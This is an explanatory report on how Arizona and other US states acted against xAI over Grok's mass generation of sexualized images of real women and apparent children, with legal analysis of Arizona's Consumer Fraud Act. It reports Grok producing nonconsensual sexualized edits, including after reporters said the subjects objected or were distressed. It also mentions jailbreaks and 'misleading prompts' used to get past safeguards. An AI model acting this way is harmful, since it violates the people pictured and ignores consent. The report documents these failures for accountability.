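# How Arizona and other US states acted against xAI over Grok's sexual images

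## The Grok images and the powers of a state attorney general

Grok is an AI chatbot that works inside X, the social network once called Twitter. It is made by xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. In late December 2025 and the first days of January 2026, X users had Grok generate and publicly post millions of sexualized pictures. Many were made from photographs of real women, and some from photographs of children, without the consent of the people shown. Arizona and California opened investigations in January, and 35 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states, jointly demanded changes. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November 2026, and New Mexico sued on 1 December. Minnesota has passed a law banning the technology itself, which xAI is challenging.

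### Grok, X and xAI

xAI released Grok in November 2023. The chatbot has its own website and app, and also a public account on X. A user who mentions that account in a post gets the answer as a reply, visible to everyone who reads the thread. Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, traces the trouble to Grok Imagine, an image and video generator that xAI launched in 2025 with a "spicy mode" for adult content. Campaigners saw the risk early. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026) quotes a letter that civil society groups sent in 2025, warning that xAI was one small step away from "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

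xAI, which made Grok, also owned X, the network on which the images appeared. It bought X on 28 March 2025, in an all-stock deal that Fortune (2026) put at $33 billion. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, a few weeks after the surge of images. Both dates come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing in June. SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the listing, enough to decide any matter that needs shareholders' approval. The common ownership of Grok and X matters legally because US law treats a company that makes content differently from one that only hosts it.

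xAI's name has changed along with its ownership. It became SpaceXAI in July 2026. On 4 October Musk told a user on X that he would rename it SpaceXSI, following President Trump's push to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). The company's legal terms now use the name SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC. This report uses "xAI" because it is simpler and was the company's name when the images were made.

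### How users had Grok alter photographs

Around Christmas 2025, X added an "Edit Image" button to the pictures on its network. According to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025), a user moved the cursor over anyone's picture, clicked an icon in the corner and typed the change they wanted, and Grok returned the new version within seconds. X did not notify the person who had posted the picture, and the feature was on by default with no way to opt out. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) says the flood of complaints began with this rollout.

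X users could also have Grok alter a picture publicly, and for free, by replying to somebody's photograph, mentioning Grok's account and adding an instruction such as "put her in a bikini". The account then posted the altered picture in the same thread, where the woman's own followers could see it. Programs that digitally undress people had existed for years, but Reuters notes that they were mostly on niche websites and Telegram channels and usually took some effort or money to use.

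On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and use of Grok to make images jumped. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted the images that Grok's account posted, using data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. The account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, before xAI began to restrict the feature.

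On 2 January, Reuters journalists watched the public requests for ten minutes and counted 102 attempts to have people edited into bikinis, most of them targeting young women. Grok fully complied in at least 21 cases, producing translucent or dental-floss-style bikinis, and partly complied in seven more. Most of these requests disappeared from X within 90 minutes, which makes it harder to prove later what users asked for.

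Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, was one of the people in the pictures. On New Year's Eve, she posted a photograph of herself in a red dress, in bed with her cat. By the next day users were asking Grok to strip her to a bikini, and when she protested on X, others asked for something more explicit. A 23-year-old American student, whom The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) calls Maddie, reported the pictures of her through X's moderation system and never got a response. Musk said that users who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. That put the blame on those users, who were often strangers to their targets.

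### How many images there were

The first widely quoted figure came from Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher. Oh analyzed the images that Grok's account posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and found about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying". The other top five websites for such content averaged 79 new images an hour over the same day, so Grok's rate was roughly 85 times theirs. The article in The Star does not include the criteria Oh used to classify the images, and a single day near the peak of a craze does not reliably indicate the rate in the surrounding weeks.

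The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that studies online abuse and disinformation, produced the larger estimate that officials and journalists have cited most. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok generated on X in the 11 days from 29 December. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports CCDH's finding that 12,995 of the 20,000, or 65%, were sexualized. Each sampled image represents about 231 generated images, which gives an estimate of 3,002,712 sexualized images, or some 190 a minute. The sample also contained 101 sexualized images of people who appeared to be children, which scales to a little over 23,000 such images.

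The three million total is more reliable than the total for children. It is based on 12,995 hits in the sample, so chance alone would shift it by only about 1% either way. The children's total is based on 101 pictures, and the same calculation gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. That range does not account for errors in judging age, which is hard to tell from a picture, especially a synthetic one.

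How CCDH sorted the images raises more doubt than how it sampled them. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH used an AI tool to identify the sexualized pictures. A CCDH spokesperson, quoted in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, called the sample "manually reviewed". Both accounts can be true if people checked the tool's output. The definition was also broad, covering any photorealistic image that showed a person in a sexual position or situation, a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or sexual fluids. CCDH did not consider the prompts, according to Engadget, so its estimate of three million includes both doctored photographs of real people and pictures of invented people that users made from text alone. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized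 images, research says* (2026) adds that CCDH did not say how many of the images were made without the consent of the person shown. Musk had sued CCDH in 2023 over its research into hate speech on X. A court dismissed that case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

A second count, made with different methods, produced a lower but broadly similar figure. Conger and colleagues took 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January, used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether an image was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. In what they called a conservative estimate, at least 41% of the 4.4 million images in their nine-day window, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. They left out men and children, which explains some of the gap between their figure and CCDH's 65%.

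Converted to hourly rates, the three results are about 6,700 for Oh, 8,300 for the Times and 11,400 for CCDH, which is closer than the headlines suggest. They differ more on the share of Grok's images that were sexualized, which Oh put at 85%, well above the other two. The order of magnitude still looks solid, because three separate analyses that sorted the pictures in different ways all produced estimates of thousands an hour. All three cover only what Grok's account posted on X, so they leave out pictures that people made in private on Grok's app and website.

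The figure for children is less well supported. AI Forensics, a nonprofit based in Paris, analyzed more than 20,000 Grok images and reported in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) that 53% contained people in minimal attire. About 2% showed someone, regardless of clothing, who appeared to be 18 or younger according to Google's Gemini model. Chan reports that these included 30 images of "young or very young" women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes, about 0.15% of the sample, compared with CCDH's 0.5%. AI Forensics collected its images between 25 December and 1 January, mostly before the surge, so its lower share does not refute CCDH's, but it does show how much the figure can vary with the collection dates and the way ages are estimated.

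### Sexualized images and illegal images

"Sexualized" is a researchers' term that covers more than any category in criminal law. Three terms recur in the states' letters, statutes and lawsuits.

*Nudification* is the use of software to turn a picture of a clothed person into a realistic nude or sexual one.

*Nonconsensual intimate images* (NCII) are nude or sexual images of a real person, genuine or fabricated, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. The older term "revenge porn" covered only some of these images.

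*Child sexual abuse material* (CSAM) means images of minors in sexual conduct or lewd display, as criminal law defines them. The US Justice Department treats the term as a broader phrase for child pornography, according to CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025*. Federal law bars producing or distributing CSAM, and many states' laws now cover images made with AI.

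CCDH's three million images include photorealistic pictures of invented women in swimsuits, which fall under none of these terms. Yukari's case is harder. She is real and did not consent, but the pictures showed her nearly naked, and many intimate-image laws depend on whether an image shows nudity or sexual acts. Whether a transparent bikini is enough depends on each state's statute. Images of children raise the same problem. Engadget describes one in CCDH's sample that somebody made by using Grok to turn a child's "before-school selfie" into a picture of her in a bikini. Most people would call that abusive, but a prosecutor would still have to show that it met the legal test of sexual conduct or lewd display.

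Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that works to stop child sexual abuse online, found users of a dark web forum sharing what the foundation called "criminal imagery", including topless pictures of girls. The users said they had made the pictures with Grok, according to the foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026). This is evidence that Grok's output included illegal images of children, but the figure of 23,000 is not a count of those images, the figure of three million is not a count of NCII, and nobody has published either count.

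### What a state attorney general can do

Abroad, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain, France, India and the European Union pressed X for answers or opened investigations. In Washington, the Federal Trade Commission declined to comment when Reuters asked about the images on 2 January, and the Federal Communications Commission did not respond. Within two weeks, state attorneys general had begun to act.

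*What Attorneys General Do*, a guide from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), describes the attorney general as the state's chief legal officer, who advises its agencies and legislature and also represents the public interest. By NAAG's count, voters elect the attorney general in 43 states. In the others, the attorney general is appointed or chosen by the legislature. Most attorneys general therefore owe their jobs to voters rather than to the governor. The Public Affairs Council, an association for people who manage companies' relations with government, says the attorney general typically controls all litigation involving the state, deciding when to investigate, where to bring a case, when to settle and for how much. It says this control can cause friction with governors and legislatures.

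In most states, local district or county attorneys bring most criminal charges, and the attorney general's criminal work is mainly on appeal. NAAG names only Alaska, Delaware and Rhode Island as states whose attorneys general can prosecute any state crime. Many attorneys general therefore could not simply charge xAI under their state's CSAM law, even if they believed the company had broken it. All attorneys general can bring civil enforcement actions, in which they can ask a court for orders and money but not prison sentences.

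A civil action by the state also spares the people in the pictures the burden of suing. A woman who sues for herself has to find a lawyer, put her name to the case or persuade a judge to let her stay anonymous, and show what the defendant did to her in particular. Maddie would not give a journalist her full name because she feared for her job prospects. An attorney general sues on behalf of the people of the state and needs no individual victim as plaintiff. But the state chooses the claims and the settlement, and the women may receive none of the money.

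In such cases, attorneys general most readily turn to consumer-protection statutes, which every state has in some form. These laws forbid businesses to deceive consumers, whether by making a false statement or, commonly, by omitting a fact that would have mattered to them. Most states also forbid unfair practices. Under a test that many of them borrow from federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The attorney general usually does not have to prove that any particular customer was fooled. The court can order the business to stop, return money and pay a penalty for each violation, so the total can grow quickly when a product has millions of users. These statutes were not written with synthetic images in mind. To use one against xAI, a state has to identify something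 untrue that the company told the public, such as its claim of "zero tolerance" for nonconsensual nudity on X, or argue that releasing the tool was itself unfair. The unfairness argument is weakened by the fact that a woman whose photograph a stranger altered may never have been a Grok customer.

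## What xAI changed and whether the changes worked

A state that accuses xAI of deceiving the public, or of releasing an unfair product, has to show how Grok responded when people asked it for sexual pictures of real people. Grok's responses changed during 2026. They also depended on whether people used Grok on X or on its separate app and website, because xAI restricted it sooner and more tightly on X.

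### How xAI designed Grok to handle sexual requests

xAI marketed Grok from the outset as a chatbot that would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". Virginia quotes that line in its lawsuit, according to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. The image tools followed the same approach. The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a consumer-protection suit against xAI in March, gives 4 August 2025 as the launch date of Grok Imagine, the generator with the "spicy" mode. By Baltimore's account, xAI made the service free to everyone about three days later and expanded its editing abilities with the release of Grok 4.1 in mid-November. On the separate app, users could also turn an uploaded photograph into a video clip of 6 to 15 seconds, with sound.

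xAI let Grok make sexual pictures of invented adults, which the states do not object to in itself, but the same product also edited photographs of real people. Grok therefore had to distinguish an invented woman from a real one who had not consented, and an adult from a child, often from only a single picture and a short request.

xAI's written instructions to the model gave it little help with either distinction. A chatbot's developer usually writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, and xAI published Grok's. As Virginia quotes it, the prompt told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily imply that a person is underage. The second instruction has an innocent reading, since people of 18 and 19 are teenagers and many speakers call grown women girls. But those words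 are among the few clues to age that a request may contain, and the instruction told Grok not to treat them as decisive. Assuming good intent has a similar cost when a stranger uploads a woman's photograph, because Grok cannot ask her. A system prompt is only one of several controls on a model, alongside its training and any filters that check requests or finished images, so these sentences do not by themselves establish what Grok would refuse.

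xAI's rules for users were much stricter than its instructions to Grok. Its acceptable use policy, in force since January 2025, forbade users to depict people's likenesses in a pornographic manner or to sexualize children. X's rules forbade posting intimate pictures of someone without that person's consent. The dispute in the lawsuits is largely about whether these rules described how the products worked or only told users how to behave.

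### The restrictions of January 2026

The first sign of a response came on 1 January, when Grok's account on X posted that there had been "isolated cases" of users getting pictures of minors in minimal clothing, and that "improvements are ongoing to block such requests entirely". Baltimore treats this as an admission by the companies. But the post ends with a count of its own characters, which suggests that Grok generated it rather than an employee. If so, it is weak evidence of what xAI knew or was doing.

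xAI's actual restrictions are easy to misread, because people could use Grok's image tools in several places and each restriction covered only some of them. On X there were Grok's public account, the "Edit Image" button and the Grok tab, which is a private chat with the bot inside X. Outside X there were the separate Grok app and website.

**Payment, 8–9 January.** Grok's public account began telling non-paying users that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers", with a link to subscribe. The limit applied only to that account, so anyone could still alter pictures for free with the "Edit Image" button, in the Grok tab, and on the app and website. The British prime minister's office objected that X had turned making unlawful images into "a premium service". X later argued that the limit would help it hold abusers accountable, presumably because subscribers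 leave payment details.

On 14 January, X's safety team announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". The restriction also applied to paying subscribers. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down* points out that the sentence covered only edits requested by mentioning the Grok account. Some coverage made the change sound broader, including the headline of Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

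In the same post on 14 January, X said it would "geoblock" the generation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, the German broadcaster DW reported. Geoblocking means switching a feature off for users in particular places. The measure covered both the Grok account and the Grok tab on X, but only in jurisdictions where such images are illegal, and X did not list those jurisdictions.

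| Restriction | Grok's public account on X | Grok tab on X | Separate app and website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image tools for paying users only (8–9 January) | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| No editing of real people into revealing clothing (14 January) | Covered, for all users | Not covered | Not covered |
| No images of real people in bikinis or underwear where illegal (14 January) | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

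The geoblock tied Grok's behavior to local law, which Musk described as a general policy. On 14 January he wrote that Grok's operating principle was to obey the laws of "any given country or state", and that he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images generated by it (Delouya, 2026, *Mother of Elon Musk's son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images*). This principle protects people unevenly across the United States, because where a state's intimate-image law requires nudity, the geoblock's wording would let X go on generating bikini pictures of real women in the Grok tab. The same day, Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, challenged his second remark in a lawsuit, alleging that users had found photographs of her at 14, fully clothed, and that Grok had undressed her in them on request.

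Grok Imagine stayed free for longer on the app and website, but by 19 March xAI had limited it to paying subscribers there as well. This reduced the number of people who could use the tool but didn't change what subscribers could make with it. xAI has also made changes for users in Minnesota, the state that banned nudification.

### Tests after the restrictions

The best evidence of improvement comes from AI Forensics, the Paris nonprofit that had found people in minimal attire in about half of the images Grok's account posted around New Year. It repeated the analysis on images from 13 and 14 January, and its report *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) put the share below 10%. X announced its ban on revealing edits only on the evening of 14 January, so most of this fall came before the announcement. The payment rule had been in place for several days, but on its own it should have reduced the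 number of requests more than the proportion that were sexual. The fall therefore supports AI Forensics' interpretation that xAI had already put some safeguards in place on X.

AI Forensics found no such improvement outside X. Working with WIRED magazine, it reported that people could still use Grok's website and app to make far more explicit pictures than on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January it was still finding synthetic images or video from Grok Imagine of people it suspected were minors, and it passed this material to French regulators.

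Journalists who tried the products in the days after the announcement got similar results. On 15 January Gizmodo asked the separate website for a picture of Musk in a bikini. The site produced it and would also remove the bikini. Gizmodo could still open the image generator in the Grok tab on X with a free account. Baltimore's complaint cites two more reports from that day: the Washington Post found that the separate app still undressed women, and WIRED concluded that the new safeguards were ineffective. On 26 January CBS News reported that verified X users and people using the app and website could still digitally undress others without consent. These were spot checks with no published success rate, so they show that Grok still produced such images but not how often requests for them succeeded.

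Only Reuters published a count. Nine of its reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and asked Grok to show the people in them in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They used the Grok chatbot rather than its public account. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* carries the results:

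| Dates | Requests | Sexualized images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

The reporters made up a story for each request, telling Grok that the picture showed a friend, a colleague or a stranger who had not agreed to the edit. In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, they also warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they said they would use the picture to degrade the person. One reporter told Grok that a male colleague had been abused as a child and did not consent, and got two more pictures of him. The reporter then said the man had seen the pictures and was crying, and Grok kept producing them.

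The lower rate in the second round may reflect a change at xAI, but the sample is too small to establish that. Even if Grok's behavior had stayed the same, a gap that size would appear by chance at least one time in ten. X and xAI did not answer when Reuters asked what they had changed between rounds. Grok produced no sexualized image for 24 of the 98 requests, but it described only seven of those requests as inappropriate. For the others, it gave no answer, returned a generic error message, or generated pictures of different, apparently invented people.

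Reuters sent the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every one. This may help the states more than Grok's success rate, because it shows that refusing such requests was feasible and that xAI's competitors were already doing it.

The reporters chose requests that would expose failures, so the 82% does not measure what share of Grok's pictures were sexualized, or what share of people who tried to undress somebody succeeded. But the test also gave Grok more reason to refuse than it would normally have, because the reporters told it that the person in the photograph objected, which a typical user does not do.

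Reuters also did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, the material most likely to break the federal Take It Down Act or similar state laws, and Grok did not produce any. The results therefore show that Grok disregarded a lack of consent, but they do not show that it made illegal images. They also do not prove X's 14 January announcement false, because its ban on revealing edits covered the public account and the reporters used the chatbot. They are harder to reconcile with X's statement in the same post that it had "zero tolerance" for nonconsensual nudity and unwanted sexual content.

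xAI may have built its fixes around women, who had received most of the attention. In early 2026, a reporter at the technology site The Verge tested Grok on photographs of himself, and it removed his clothes for free on the app, on the website and in the chatbot on X. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* adds that the website did not require an account.

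There is less evidence from later in the year, and it is more mixed. WIRED reported in June that Grok was still hosting sexualized deepfakes of famous women. In July, researchers at the security company Mindgard got Grok to generate images of nude women, although Grok repeatedly refused when journalists tried the same method, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). Mindgard's founder thought the method could be adapted to real people's likenesses, but the company had not demonstrated this.

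The most recent result comes from a Guardian comparison of four AI assistants, published on 1 October. Its reporter gave them an AI-made picture of a woman in a hijab. Grok removed the hijab when asked but, like ChatGPT, declined to remove a dress. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) reports that Grok then offered milder edits, such as swapping the dress for underwear or other clothes, or baring only part of the body. In January, Grok had put Reuters' reporters in bikinis even after being told that they objected, so the refusal suggests some progress, though the offer of milder edits weakens that evidence. One exchange about an invented woman cannot show how Grok now treats photographs of real people, and no news organization or research group has published a repeat of Reuters' larger test.

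### Bad actors and xAI's suit against a user

xAI blames the people who made the requests. When Virginia and Oregon sued in November, the company called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent", whether real or AI-made, and said that neither it nor explicit images of real people made without consent had any place on X or in Grok. It attributed the misuse of its image tool to "bad actors", said that it had responded promptly with stronger safeguards, and added that it takes action against offending accounts and notifies the police. It had been less forthcoming earlier in the year, when it repeatedly answered Reuters' questions with the words "Legacy Media Lies".

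xAI acted sooner on X than on the separate app and website. Its first restriction on X came eight or nine days after the surge that followed Musk's bikini post. The app and website stayed open to non-paying users until some time before 19 March, more than two months after the first reports.

On 14 July xAI sued a user, Terry Wayne Harwood, for breach of contract in the federal court for the Northern District of Texas. Police in South Carolina had arrested him and three other men earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting a minor. According to *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* (Maruf, 2026), xAI alleges that Harwood opened several accounts and used "misleading prompts" to get around Grok's safeguards, turning ordinary photographs of adults and minors into explicit ones without the knowledge of the people pictured. xAI argues that this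 broke its terms of service and acceptable use policy. It wants a court declaration to that effect and unspecified damages, and says that his conduct exposed it to "significant legal risk and reputational damage".

The suit helps xAI by showing the company enforcing its rules, and by presenting Grok as a product with safeguards that a determined offender got around by deception. But to win, xAI has to prove that Grok generated CSAM from photographs of real children, which is awkward because Musk said in January that he was not aware of it ever doing so. Harwood's case is also little guide to the users of early January, many of whom got what they asked for without deception.

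In the same suit, xAI said that during 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for suspected child abuse material, leading to at least 244 arrests. Such large numbers are hard to reconcile with the claim that xAI ignored the problem. However, they do not separate images that Grok made from images that users uploaded, or attempts that Grok blocked from attempts that succeeded. They also cover only material involving children, so they do not show what happened when adult women complained.

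Those gaps matter because outsiders can count only what Grok posts in public. Exchanges on the app, on the website and in the Grok tab are private, so xAI's own staff are best placed to say how often Grok refused ordinary users' requests, if the company kept the records. An attorney general can order a company to hand over such records before filing a lawsuit.

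## Arizona's investigation and its consumer-fraud law

On 15 January 2026 Kris Mayes, Arizona's attorney general, announced an investigation into Grok. The day before, X had said it was stopping Grok's public account from editing real people into revealing clothing. Mayes did not say which law anyone might have broken. The most likely basis for a civil case is the Arizona Consumer Fraud Act, which gives her wide powers to demand records and lets her keep the answers secret. But the Act covers only conduct connected with a sale or an advertisement, and at the height of the surge anyone on X could use Grok for free to alter photographs.

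### What Mayes announced

The announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Investigation into X’s AI Chatbot*, concerned reports that people had used Grok to make and spread "potentially illegal and harmful content", including sexual abuse imagery of children, and that they might also have used it to make nonconsensual images. Mayes said technology companies "do not get a free pass" to build powerful tools and then look the other way. She said she was investigating "to determine whether Arizona law has been violated".

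When a news service asked what had prompted the investigation, her communications director, Richie Taylor, pointed to a WIRED article and said that "these reports and others" had led the office to Grok. According to The Center Square's *California, Arizona launch investigations into Grok*, the WIRED article described "violent, sexual imagery of adults" and "sexualized videos of apparent minors". Such material is closer to what criminal law covers than the bikini pictures that spread on X around New Year.

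Mayes also asked Arizonans to file a complaint if they believed Grok had harmed them. Complaints could provide identifiable people in Arizona, with pictures and dates, which national press coverage mostly lacked. The Center Square gave readers the address of the office's page for criminal complaints, although the office has a separate page for consumer complaints. This may mean that Mayes was considering Arizona's criminal laws on child abuse images and intimate images, or equally that the office expected people to report such images as crimes.

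The announcement did not accuse a particular company of breaking a particular law. It named no statute, set no deadline and reported no finding. It mentioned X and Musk but not xAI, the company that made Grok. Mayes later signed the joint letter from 35 attorneys general, but that did not commit her to a legal theory in Arizona either.

Mayes will probably rely on the Consumer Fraud Act if she sues xAI. Virginia and Oregon used their consumer-protection statutes against the company in November, and Mayes sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for consumer fraud in October. When her predecessor acted against Google for tracking people's locations, the Act was the only power he had over the company, according to the reporter Howard Fischer.

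### What the Consumer Fraud Act forbids

The Act is article 7 of chapter 10 in title 44 of the Arizona Revised Statutes. The Arizona Legislature's *44-1522. Unlawful practices; intended interpretation of provisions* contains the Act's central ban, which covers any "deceptive or unfair act or practice" that occurs "in connection with the sale or advertisement of any merchandise". It also covers leaving out a material fact if the business intends others to rely on the omission. The ban applies "whether or not any person has in fact been misled, deceived or damaged".

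If Mayes argued that X's claim of "zero tolerance" for nonconsensual nudity was false, she would have to prove that the claim was misleading and was connected to selling or advertising something, but not that any subscriber had believed it and lost money.

Mayes could also argue that releasing the tool was unfair, whatever the companies had said about it. The same section allows Arizona's courts to take guidance from the Federal Trade Commission and the federal courts, so a judge can apply the federal unfairness test, which weighs unavoidable injury to consumers against any benefits. A woman can do little to stop a stranger from editing her photograph except keep every picture of herself off the internet. xAI could answer that adults enjoy a permissive image generator, but that benefit does not depend on letting users digitally undress real people, and Reuters found that three competing chatbots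 refused such requests. It is harder to say whether the people injured were "consumers."

The Act has two exemptions, both in section 44-1523, and neither seems likely to help xAI. One protects newspapers, other printed publications and broadcasters that carry somebody else's advertisement without knowing the advertiser's purpose. It does not mention websites, and X and Grok had the same owner. The other protects advertisements that comply with the Federal Trade Commission's rules and the statutes it administers. Those statutes forbid deceptive advertising, so this exemption would not protect an advertising claim that a court found deceptive.

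### How an investigation works

An investigation can start before anyone has proof. Under section 44-1524, *Powers of attorney general*, the attorney general needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that someone has broken the Act, is breaking it or is about to. She can then do three things without asking a judge first:

- require a company to file a written report, under oath, on the facts of its sales or advertising;
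- question any person under oath about those sales or advertising;
- examine any record, document or account she thinks necessary, which under the Act's definitions includes copying it.

Lawyers call such an order a civil investigative demand, though the Act uses only the word "demand". The attorney general does need a court order to seize and keep records.

She can also subpoena people and companies she does not suspect of wrongdoing. FindLaw's text of *§ 44-1526. Subpoena; hearing; rules and regulations* allows subpoenas to "any person" and lets the office serve them inside or outside Arizona. Mayes could therefore seek testimony from former xAI employees, or records from a contractor that helped test Grok. Service outside the state is essential because neither xAI nor X has its headquarters in Arizona.

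Arizona could use these powers to answer questions that journalists and researchers could not. xAI's logs might show how often Grok refused ordinary users, and how many of those users were in Arizona. Internal messages might show whether employees warned managers before the "Edit Image" button appeared, and why the company restricted the public account a week or more before it limited the app. A demand for the marketing plans behind "spicy mode" would fit the Act especially well, since the required report must concern sales or advertising.

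The public may see none of this for years. According to Counsel Stack's *§ 44-1525 — Confidentiality of information or evidence*, whatever people give the attorney general stays confidential unless she judges that publishing it would serve "the ends of justice and the public interest". Even then, she may not publish the names of the interested parties. The rule makes it easier for a woman to hand over pictures she does not want anyone else to see. It also protects xAI's trade secrets and prevents outsiders from telling whether an investigation is active.

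A company that objects to a demand can refuse to comply with all or part of it. Usually the two sides first negotiate its scope. If they cannot agree, the attorney general has to go to court under the procedure in FindLaw's *§ 44-1527. Failure to supply information or obey subpoena; hearing*. She petitions the superior court, the company gets notice and a hearing, and the judge decides whether she has reasonable cause. She can ask the judge to review her evidence in private, in which case the company has to argue against material it has not seen.

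If the court finds reasonable cause, it must grant appropriate relief, which can include holding the company in contempt or barring it from selling or advertising the product under investigation until it complies. xAI could therefore, in principle, lose its Arizona subscribers by refusing to produce documents. With so much published evidence of what Grok did, xAI would struggle to argue that Mayes had no grounds for suspicion. It would do better to argue that the conduct had nothing to do with a sale or an advertisement and so fell outside the Act.

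The attorney general can also informally ask a company to respond to a complaint. Such a request doesn't carry this threat, and the company can ignore it unless she gets a court order. Mayes has not said whether she sent xAI a formal demand, an informal request or nothing.

### How an investigation can end

The attorney general could simply drop the matter. The sections on investigations set no time limit and do not require her to announce that she has finished, so an investigation can lapse without the public hearing of it.

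The attorney general can also settle without suing by accepting an "assurance of discontinuance" under section 44-1530, a written promise to stop the practice that a superior court judge must approve. It can include payment of the state's expenses and restitution to the people affected. The company does not admit breaking the law, but if it breaks the promise within six years, the breach counts as *prima facie* proof of a violation, meaning the state wins on that point unless the company produces evidence to the contrary. xAI's promise might be to block edits that undress real people, on the app and website as well as on X. That would be more useful to the state than another policy announcement, because the results of repeating Reuters' test could then become evidence in court.

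The third possibility is a lawsuit. Under section 44-1528, *Remedies; injunction; other reliefs; receiver*, the attorney general can ask a court to forbid the practice, restore money to people who lost it, and make the company give up its profits from the practice. A court could order a refund for a subscriber who paid for Grok because of a false claim about its safety. But a woman whose photograph a stranger altered would have no payment to recover, and any profits xAI gave up would go into a state fund for consumers.

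Section 44-1531, *Violations; civil penalties*, adds civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. Its definition of "willful" includes cases where a company "should have known" that its conduct was of the prohibited kind. The warning that civil society groups sent xAI in 2025 would help the state meet that standard. X's announcement of 14 January would also help, because it makes it hard to claim ignorance about pictures that people made on the app afterward.

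The section does not define what counts as one violation, so the size of any penalty would depend heavily on how a court counted them. If a court counted each Arizonan who subscribed after seeing a false statement as a violation, 1,000 subscribers would expose xAI to up to $10 million. If it treated the statement as one violation however many people read it, the maximum would be $10,000.

### Arizona's case against Google

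The Act's best-known test against a technology company also began with a press report. In 2018 the Associated Press revealed that some of Google's apps kept storing people's locations after they turned off the "location history" setting. Mark Brnovich, Mayes's Republican predecessor, opened an investigation that year and sued Google in state court in 2020, according to Axios' *Google settles Arizona location data suit for $85 million* (2022).

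Google's main defense, in its *Motion to Dismiss* (2020), was that its apps, operating system and Chrome browser "are not sold to Arizona consumers as the statute requires; they are free". It also accused Brnovich of trying to turn a fraud statute into the kind of privacy law that Arizona's legislators were still considering. xAI could easily adapt this second argument by saying that Arizona has separate laws on intimate images, and that an attorney general should not use the Consumer Fraud Act to fill any gaps the legislature left in them.

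Judge Timothy Thomason was initially quite sympathetic to Google. The Arizona Daily Star reported his ruling that "there has to be a sale" and that "gratuitous transfers are clearly not covered". He let Brnovich try to prove that the relevant sale was Google's sale of advertising, but thought those ad sales were "far removed" from the alleged deception of phone users.

In January 2022 Google asked Thomason for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and he mostly refused. In response to the argument that the Act doesn't cover free apps, he wrote that nothing in it requires a payment and that the apps were arguably not free, because users gave up their location data in exchange. That data "can certainly be considered valuable consideration under the act", according to Your Valley's *Judge Google must go to court in Arizona suit*. The Act defines a sale as one for "any consideration", the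 legal term for whatever each side gives up in a bargain.

Google compared its apps to free newspapers and broadcast radio. Thomason rejected the comparison because newspapers and radio stations run the same advertisements for everyone and require nothing from their audience, whereas Google allegedly collected each user's location and used it to target advertisements to that user.

The ruling was only a partial victory for the state. MediaPost's *Google Can't Shake Arizona AG's Location Privacy Suit* reports that Thomason left for trial the question of whether Google had traded its services for data. According to Fox Business' *Google must face Arizona lawsuit against tracking services, judge rules*, he called the state's attempt to link the deception to a sale "at times, somewhat strained" and rejected the theory based on selling advertising space to other companies. The strongest part of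 the case concerned phones, which people had clearly bought.

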